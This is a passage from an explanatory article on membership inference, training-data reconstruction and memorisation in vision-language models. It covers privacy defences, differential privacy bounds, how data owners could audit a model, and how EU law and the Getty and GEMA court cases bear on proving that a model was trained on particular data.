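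The method requires a second model, so nobody can apply it directly to a downloaded model. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replace model B with an existing text model that finds similar captions. They report that published open models memorise less overall than similar models trained on part of the data. But a substitute may miss patterns that a real second model would have learned, and the test would then count those patterns as memorisation. In their experiments on image-only models, different reference models agreed on only about 40% of images, and the researchers warn that this can lead to overestimates.

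### Can someone reconstruct a training image?

In *LeakyCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to rebuild a training image from its caption. The attacker needs the exact caption and the model's weights. The method first fine-tunes the image encoder so that small changes to an image have less effect on its vector, which makes the search for an image easier. It then uses 2,000 other image-caption pairs to learn a matrix that converts a caption's vector into an approximate image vector. It adjusts an image's pixels until the encoder's output matches that vector. Finally, the image generator Stable Diffusion sharpens the result.

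On one CLIP model, 4.2% of 5,000 LAION images came out "highly similar" to the originals, meaning they passed four similarity thresholds at once. For a set of faces, the figure was 5.68%. On a larger CLIP model, the figures were only 0.8% for the LAION images and 1.02% for the faces.

These figures don't measure how much the model remembered, because more than 98% of the images in the main test sets had been in the training data. Given a detailed caption of a plain white chair, a model might produce a close match even if it had never trained on the picture. To measure how much the model remembered, Chen and colleagues would have to report the success rate for similar images outside the training data.

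They checked whether Stable Diffusion could produce the LAION images from the captions alone, and it succeeded for 0.4% of them. But before the sharpening step, only 1.0% of their reconstructions were highly similar, so most of the 4.2% passed the thresholds only with Stable Diffusion's help.

Chen and colleagues also used poor reconstructions as a membership test and report AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. This test did include non-members, but they came from a different source than the members. The members were photographs from a standard face dataset, while for the non-members they cite Hintersdorf and colleagues, who had found only eight people missing from LAION. The result may reflect the difference between the two sets of photographs. If all 314 non-member photographs show those eight people, the effective sample is also much smaller than 314.

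### Defences that change the training

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that attempts to extract training data work best on items with many copies. Removing exact copies takes little effort, but it leaves different photographs of one person, and scans of one patient, in the data. It also doesn't prevent all memorisation. Jayaraman and colleagues thank a colleague for a de-duplicated version of LAION, which suggests that their models memorised pairs that had no duplicates.

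They also measured how four changes to training affected the gap between models A and B. Accuracy here means the share of images in ImageNet, a standard collection, that a model classifies correctly without further training.

- Stopping after 20 epochs instead of 200 reduced memorisation but also lowered accuracy, and some memorisation remained.
- Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, improved accuracy and slightly reduced memorisation. The default setting was probably too weak for a dataset of this size.
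- Changing the temperature in the loss did not help. One setting lowered accuracy from 25.2% to 21.7% and increased memorisation.
- Hiding a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training worked best. The precision gap fell from 9.1 to 3.4 points, and accuracy from 25.2% to 24.1%.

CLIP's developers already cropped images at random, and hiding words does something similar for captions. But the déjà vu test uses the caption to look for the image, and hiding words weakens that link, so the gap might have fallen less on a test that starts from the image. *Captured by Captions* criticises the déjà vu test for counting only objects and ignoring features such as their positions. Using its own measure, it reports that developers can reduce memorisation without losing performance.

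Regularisation can also make it harder to tell which examples a captioning model was fine-tuned on. *Are Neuro-Inspired Multi-Modal Vision-Language Models Resilient to Membership Inference Privacy Leakage?* adds a penalty that encourages neighbouring features inside the network to respond alike. The experiments draw 400 members and 400 non-members at random from the same dataset, so the two groups are matched, but the models trained on only 320 of the members. With the penalty, the average AUC of a test that compares generated captions with true ones fell from 0.94 to 0.63 for BLIP on COCO.

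The paper says the penalty doesn't significantly reduce caption quality. Its results support this on COCO but not on the NoCaps dataset, where the average similarity between BLIP's captions and the true ones fell from 0.63 to 0.49 for unseen images, while the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.73. The paper also counts a fall in AUC from 0.56 to 0.29 on another model as an improvement in privacy, but a tester who reversed the score would have an AUC of 0.71.

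### What does differential privacy guarantee?

The defences above reduce the leak that a particular test measured, whereas differential privacy limits every possible test. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one item and any set $A$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

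Let $D$ include the hospital's pair and $D'$ leave it out, and let $A$ contain all the models on which some test would flag that pair. The probability on the left is then the test's TPR for this pair and the one on the right is its FPR, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible $\delta$, a test can find at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by at most 2.7, so it can raise a 1% probability of membership to at most 2.7%.

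The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. Applying it to the models for which the test does *not* flag the pair gives a second limit, $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$. Together, the two limits cap both AUC and balanced accuracy at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 0.73 for $\varepsilon = 1$.

Gomez's best test had an AUC of only 0.534 on a large CLIP model without any such protection, so the measured average leak can already be smaller than the guarantee allows. But the guarantee covers every pair, including one with a scan of a very rare tumour, and it also holds against tests that nobody has invented yet.

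The usual way to reduce the leak is to change each training step. The developer calculates a separate gradient for each image-text pair, scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a pair with a gradient norm of 4.25 can move the weights no further than a pair with a norm of 1. This protects unusual pairs, but it probably also makes rare diseases harder to learn.

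With CLIP's loss, clipping each pair's gradient separately doesn't limit the pair's full influence, because each pair also affects the losses of the others in its batch. A captioning model avoids this problem because it has a separate loss for each item.

The standard differential privacy guarantee covers each image-text pair separately. If a patient has five pairs in the data, $\varepsilon = 1$ for each pair becomes $\varepsilon = 5$ for the patient, and the factor $e^\varepsilon$ rises from 2.7 to 148. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test could then find up to 15% of such patients. The same calculation applies to five copies of one scan. To give each patient the protection that a single pair gets, a developer has to limit the combined influence of all of that patient's pairs.

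The guarantee also covers only the training stage in which the developer used the method. If a hospital uses the method to fine-tune a model that contains CLIP's encoder, the guarantee protects the hospital's patients but not the people in CLIP's original training data.

### What does private training cost?

Researchers have trained models with differential privacy on web-scale image-text data, but the models are less accurate and the formal guarantee is weak. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a captioning model on 233 million LAION pairs with $\varepsilon = 8$. A linear classifier using the model's image features was 65.8% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 56.5% for the best earlier private model. Radford and colleagues reported 76% to 85% for linear classifiers on features from CLIP's transformer-based encoders,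 which were trained without differential privacy. The models also differ in their data and training objective, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost to privacy.

With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981. The guarantee would allow a test to find nearly every member at an FPR of 1%, and still about 30% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. Real tests usually find far fewer members than these limits allow, and the noise and shortened gradients may still help in practice, but a developer relying on the formula alone could promise a patient little protection.

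### Why hiding outputs doesn't protect published weights

A company that offers a model as a service can restrict what users see. Withholding token probabilities blocks tests based on the loss or the Rényi entropy, but users can still compare the generated text with the true text, or test a whole set of images. A service built on a contrastive model could return only the best match instead of vectors or similarities, but the test by Hintersdorf and colleagues would still work because it needs only the name the model returns.

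Adding noise to the outputs has similar limits. Cheng and colleagues added noise to the vectors that a CLIP model returned and described this as differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$. With one training photograph per person, a version of their test that also uses a real photograph was 87% accurate, down from 95%. If the guarantee had covered the training data, accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members could not have exceeded about 73%. They set the noise for a single answer, but their test uses many thousands, so a tester can average much of the noise away. Their test also needs gradients, and a tester who has the weights can run the model without the noise.

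Defences that only hide or alter outputs stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model and calculate the probabilities, vectors and gradients. Removing duplicates, training for fewer epochs, hiding caption words, regularisation and differentially private training all change the weights, so their effect remains after publication. Of these, only differentially private training comes with a guarantee against gradient tests, and the experiments on hiding caption words and on the neuro-inspired penalty didn't include such tests.

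Developers who work with confidential records therefore need to check a model before they release it. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, describe secure research facilities where model owners must first show that a model doesn't disclose information about the people in its training data. The strongest tests require many shadow models, so Preen and Smith looked for a warning sign in the weights that needs less computation. One candidate is the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, and three equal values give 3.

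Among small classifiers of images and tabular data, the shadow-model test of Carlini and colleagues was more successful on models with a higher stable rank. Stable rank predicted the test's success better than the difference between training and test accuracy did. Nobody has shown that this holds for vision-language models, and a single number for a whole model can't identify which patients are exposed.

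## What can an auditor, a regulator or a court conclude from a positive result?

A positive result multiplies the odds that an item was in the training data by the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. To interpret the result, an auditor therefore needs the odds before the test and both rates for similar items.

The rates have to be for similar items because false positives are not spread evenly. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company in court of training on sensitive data. The company responds by showing how often the same test wrongly flags non-members that closely resemble its training data.

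Suppose a test detects 25% of members at an average false positive rate of 5%. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a scan was in the training data by five. If the false positive rate is 20% for scans that resemble the training data, a positive result on one of them multiplies those odds by only 1.25. A hospital might get a positive result for its scan just because the developers trained on a very similar scan from another hospital.

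### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership test on ordinary data can convince a judge that developers trained a commercial model on it. The error rate that matters to the accused developers is the chance that the test would flag an item if they had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the item. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and hardly anyone could afford the computation.

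Testers estimate the false positive rate (FPR) by running the one existing model on many known non-members and counting the flags. This doesn't measure how often the test would flag a particular scan across models trained without it. Suppose a hospital's scan would have a loss of 0 on half of all models trained without it and a loss of 1 on the other half, while every other unseen scan always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag a comparison scan, so its estimated FPR would be zero even though the true rate for the hospital's scan is 50%.

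The comparison items must also resemble the suspected items. To avoid a difference in age, some researchers compare items from just before and just after the date the developers stopped collecting data. Zhang and colleagues object that this covers only a narrow window and that the stated date may be wrong. The developers may also have copied a website a year before that date, in which case none of the suspected items from that site are members.

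A low false positive rate on a public benchmark doesn't solve the problem either, because it applies only to the benchmark's models and data. Zhang and colleagues still consider membership tests sound in the laboratory, where researchers can retrain the model, and useful for narrowing down a list of candidates. They object to using the tests as proof against a model whose training data is secret.

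### Planting a random item before release

Data owners can get a known FPR by supplying the randomness themselves. Before publishing a photograph, an archive draws a code at random from a list, puts it in the caption and keeps the unused codes secret. After the model's release, it scores every code on the list and ranks them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the archive flags the published code whenever it ranks among the top $k$ of a list $\mathcal{X}$,

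$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The proof starts from the fact that at most $k$ codes can rank in any model's top $k$. If the developers never trained on the published code, the archive's draw had no effect on the model, so the published code is equally likely to hold any rank. This holds even if the model behaves oddly on one particular code, because the archive was unlikely to have drawn that code.

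For example, the archive draws one code to publish from a list of 101 and keeps the other 100 as alternatives. It pairs the photograph with 101 captions that differ only in the code and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair. Because the photograph is the same in every pair, how easy it is to describe doesn't affect the ranking. If the published code ranks first, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the developers did not train on the code) is 1/101, or just under 1%. If it ranks second, the p-value is about 2%.

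This result does not make it 99% likely that the developers trained on the photograph, because that probability also depends on the odds before the test. Suppose the published code would rank first 30% of the time if they had trained on it, and 0.99% of the time if they had not. Ranking first then multiplies the odds that they did by 0.30/0.0099, or about 30. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%, but starting odds of 1 to 99 give a probability of only 23%.

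The archive must also choose its score before it looks at the results. If it tried 48 unrelated scores, the number of combinations Li and colleagues tried for LLaVA, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one ranked the published code first by luck alone.

Planting several items strengthens the evidence. Suppose the archive tosses a coin for each of 20 photographs to choose between two codes, and the model later scores the published code higher for 16 of them. Chance alone would produce 16 or more only 0.6% of the time. This figure holds even if all 20 photographs come from the same photographer, because the calculation only requires the coin tosses to be independent.

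Planted items may go undetected. One image-caption pair among 400 million hardly changes a model, so the archive would probably have to repeat a code in many captions. Developers might then remove the repeats as duplicates, discard the pairs because a meaningless code makes the caption match its image less well, or replace the captions. Planting also can't help with data that is already public. A hospital should never add invented wording to a real clinical report, though it could plant a code in the caption of a figure it publishes.

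Watermarking spreads the random signal through the data instead. For text, the owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then favours the green ones when writing. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words more often. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which this effect was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. One hospital could never supply 5% of a web-scale dataset, but its reports might well make up that much of a small fine-tuning set.

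They also accept extraction as proof, where a model reproduces a long and unusual piece of the data. If a tester tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and there are $|\mathcal{U}|$ equally plausible outputs, the FPR is roughly $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$ at most. Suppose a model shown the hospital's scan produces the report's random ten-digit reference number, which appears neither on the scan nor in the prompt. With 100 prompts, the chance of a lucky match is about one in 100 million. Producing "No acute abnormality" would prove nothing, because very few outputs are plausible there.

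### Twins, whole collections and training records

Some owners have unpublished versions of their published work. A newspaper, for example, might compare a model's loss on an article with its loss on earlier drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article differs from a draft in quality and completeness, so a model might have a lower loss on the article even if it wasn't trained on it.

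They also point out that publishing an item changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many articles mention Harry Potter.

An archive can remove the difference in quality by taking pairs of nearly identical frames, each pair from one shoot, and choosing at random which frame to publish and which to keep offline. If the model consistently favours the published frames, publication must have affected its training data. The developers could still have found the pictures on other websites, so this result may be enough for an archive that wants to know whether they used its pictures, but not for one that accuses them of copying from its own site.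 An obscure photograph is unlikely to inspire much else on the web, so the model is much less likely to have learned about it from other material than it is with Harry Potter.

Testing a whole collection makes a weak signal easier to detect, but it also makes a small bias easier to mistake for evidence of training. Suppose two collections differ by 0.05 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to training. With 2,000 items in each, the difference is 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant, but with 20,000 in each it is 5 standard errors and looks like overwhelming evidence of training. Larger collections therefore need more closely matched comparison sets.

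The most direct way to find out whether a particular file was in the training data is to check the training records. A file list with hashes can settle the question without any statistics, provided the records are complete and genuine. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows for small image classifiers that a model owner who wants to rebut a membership claim can construct a plausible training log that omits the disputed item. An inspector should therefore prefer records made at the time, such as download logs and stored copies of the data, to a log that the developers produce after an accusation.

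### How an image archive could audit an open model

Suppose an archive suspects that developers used its photographs to train a CLIP-type model with public weights. In 2022, while testing a new website, the archive randomly selected 2,000 of 4,000 new photographs and put them online with their captions. It kept the other 2,000 offline until after the model's release.

1. **Choose the non-members.** The 2,000 withheld photographs are the best choice because chance alone separates them from the published ones. The archive checks that no customer received them early and searches both halves for near-copies.
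2. **Run a model-free check.** It trains a classifier on half of the photographs and captions to tell published from withheld, and tests it on the rest. With 1,000 of each in the test, the AUC should be between about 0.475 and 0.525. At 0.58, the archive should stop and find out what went wrong with the split.
3. **Choose the signal.** It picks one score in advance, such as Gomez's combination of loss and gradient norm, and uses the same set of other captions for every photograph. GradAudit would be difficult to use because the archive has no confirmed members.
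4. **Set the threshold.** For the collection as a whole, it calculates the difference between the two halves' average scores, then shuffles the labels 9,999 times and counts how often the difference is at least as large. It decides beforehand to report a positive result only if the p-value is below 0.1%. To flag single photographs, it sets the threshold so that 1% of the withheld ones score above it.
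5. **Write the report.** It gives both sets' sizes and origins, the result of the model-free check, every score that the archive tried, and the p-value. It also includes the code, so that the developers' own experts can repeat the test.

If the developers trained on all 2,000 published photographs and the test worked as well as it did on Gomez's largest model, the difference would be about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 tests. The archive could then say with confidence that publishing the photographs had affected the model's training data.

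The archive still couldn't tell which photographs the developers had used. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would flag about 35 of the published photographs and 20 of the withheld ones. The archive would therefore expect about 20 of the 35 flags even if the model had trained on none of its photographs.

The audit could also easily fail. If the developers had kept only the 40% of pairs whose image and caption matched best, as Gomez did, the difference would shrink to about 1.5 standard errors. The p-value would be around 6%, far above the threshold the archive had set.

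### How the wrong comparison set produces a false accusation

If the archive had withheld nothing, it might use an image generator to make a picture from each caption and treat these pictures as non-members, because no developer could have trained on them.

Zhu and colleagues compared recent Flickr photographs with pictures generated by DALL-E, none of which were in the models' training data. With the threshold set so that 5% of the DALL-E pictures scored above it, the MaxRényi-K% test flagged 21% of the photographs on LLaVA-1.5 and 63% on LLaVA-OneVision. An archive that held those 300 photographs and relied on this test would have wrongly accused LLaVA-OneVision's developers of training on 190 of them, while stating a false positive rate of 5%.

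A model-free check would have prevented this, because it separates the same images almost perfectly.

Using wrong captions as stand-ins for non-members carries a similar risk, and may explain the high Studio Ghibli estimates.

### Who can demand weights or records?

An outsider normally needs a legal power or a court order to see a closed model's weights or training records. In a lawsuit, the parties can also agree on terms for disclosure. In a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 to let the authors' representatives inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access.

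In the GradAudit paper, Zhu and colleagues write that regulations such as the EU's Digital Services Act "explicitly require model providers to grant the necessary access" for checking compliance. This is wrong as a general statement, because the Act applies to online intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines, and has no separate category for model providers.

The Digital Services Act's strongest access rules, in Articles 40 and 72, cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can demand these companies' data and order access to their databases and algorithms, but only to check compliance with the Act. A model built into a very large search engine could come under these rules. The rules give the hospital no right to inspect LLaVA-Med.

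Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must include their main public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer domains. It doesn't list individual works or files. An archive might find its own domain there, which would make it more likely, even before any test, that its files were in the training data, but a hospital couldn't use the summary to find a scan that appeared in a journal article.

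This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the providers of older ones have until August 2027. It covers both open-weight and closed models, but many of the models in membership research probably fall outside it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. CLIP doesn't generate language, images or video.

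The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, including those that show where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. If the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, although that wording could include them. Rights holders and patients can't use these powers themselves.

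The Act also gives national authorities access to the training data of high-risk AI systems. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date.

Data protection law already covers patients' records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities can order a developer to provide personal data and any other information they need for an investigation. A patient can also ask a developer whether it holds their data, but the developer may reply that it can't identify one person among millions of unnamed images.

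### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so some developers argue that it doesn't apply to their finished models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

To count as anonymous, a model must have an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. For a model with published weights, these would include gradient tests and reconstruction attempts.

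The Board lists resistance to membership inference, extraction and reconstruction among the evidence that authorities can consider. A sound positive result would therefore count against a claim that the model is anonymous, especially if membership itself revealed a diagnosis. An average AUC near 0.5 would only weakly support the claim, because a few patients with rare conditions could still be easy to identify.

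Under the Opinion, an authority may also conclude that a developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance if the developer's documentation doesn't show that it took effective steps to make the model anonymous. The authority can therefore act on missing records without first proving that a particular scan was in the training data.

### What did *Getty Images v Stability AI* decide?

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It originally claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court therefore never decided whether training on the photographs infringed copyright.

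In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge, Smith (2025), rejected Getty's remaining and narrower copyright claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point, and in her view Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty succeeded on a few trade mark points because some versions of the model had generated images with Getty's watermarks.

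The judge's conclusion about the weights doesn't settle the scientific question of memorisation. Both sides agreed that the model didn't store the photographs, so she didn't have to weigh competing evidence on that point. Her conclusion also has little bearing on anonymity under the GDPR, since a model could reveal something about a person without containing a copy of any photograph.

The evidence of training came from documents and admissions, so Getty didn't need a membership test to establish it. Stability's published descriptions of its models named subsets of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Stability admitted that one of these subsets listed about 12.3 million of Getty's images and videos, and that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites. It also agreed not to dispute that certain sample works were in the training data of several model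 versions.

Smith nevertheless declined to say how many of Getty's works Stability had used. She noted that a work's presence in the original dataset doesn't prove that the model was trained on it, because the developers had filtered the dataset first. She also gave little weight to a Getty witness's count, partly because the witness had limited understanding of how others had produced it. An auditor who presents a membership score but can't explain the comparison set could face the same criticism.

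The watermarks in the generated images resemble an item planted by accident. They are strong evidence that the model had trained on watermarked pictures, but they don't identify which ones. Getty also had no evidence of how the number of watermarked training images affected the number of watermarks in the output, so the judge couldn't infer the first number from the second.

The copyright ruling may not be final. In the High Court's decision on permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge let Getty challenge her reading of "infringing copy", on which she thought reasonable lawyers could differ. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

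One week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in *GEMA v OpenAI*, holding that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were copies under German law. The evidence was that simple prompts had extracted the lyrics from ChatGPT. A membership score alone would have been much weaker evidence, because it can suggest that a model trained on a song without showing that the model can reproduce it.

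### Why a negative result doesn't clear the developers

A test that misses nearly all members will usually give a negative result whether or not the developers used the data. On the model trained on 400 million pairs, Gomez's best test missed more than 98% of members at an FPR of 1%. A negative result multiplies the odds of membership by

$$\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.9825}{0.99} \approx 0.992$$

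If the hospital thought there was a 50% chance that the developers had trained on its scan, a negative result would lower that to 49.8%.

The hospital may also have tested the wrong report, or the wrong model or version of it. The developers might have trained on the scan with a rewritten report, used it at an early stage whose effects later training erased, or trained a different model on it.

Legally, copying an image may matter more than whether the model's weights retain any trace of it. Stability's developers had to download the images behind LAION's links before they could train on them. A developer who downloads a patient's scan and filters it out before training has still copied the scan and processed the patient's data, even though the model was never trained on it.

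Developers who want to use a test to clear themselves should first show that it can detect members. They could add 1,000 artificial scan-report pairs, similar to the hospital's, to the training data and report how many the test detects. If it detected 950 at an FPR of 1%, a negative result would cut the odds that a similar pair was a member to about a twentieth of what they were. If it detected only 20, a negative result would barely change the odds, and the hospital would have to ask for the records.
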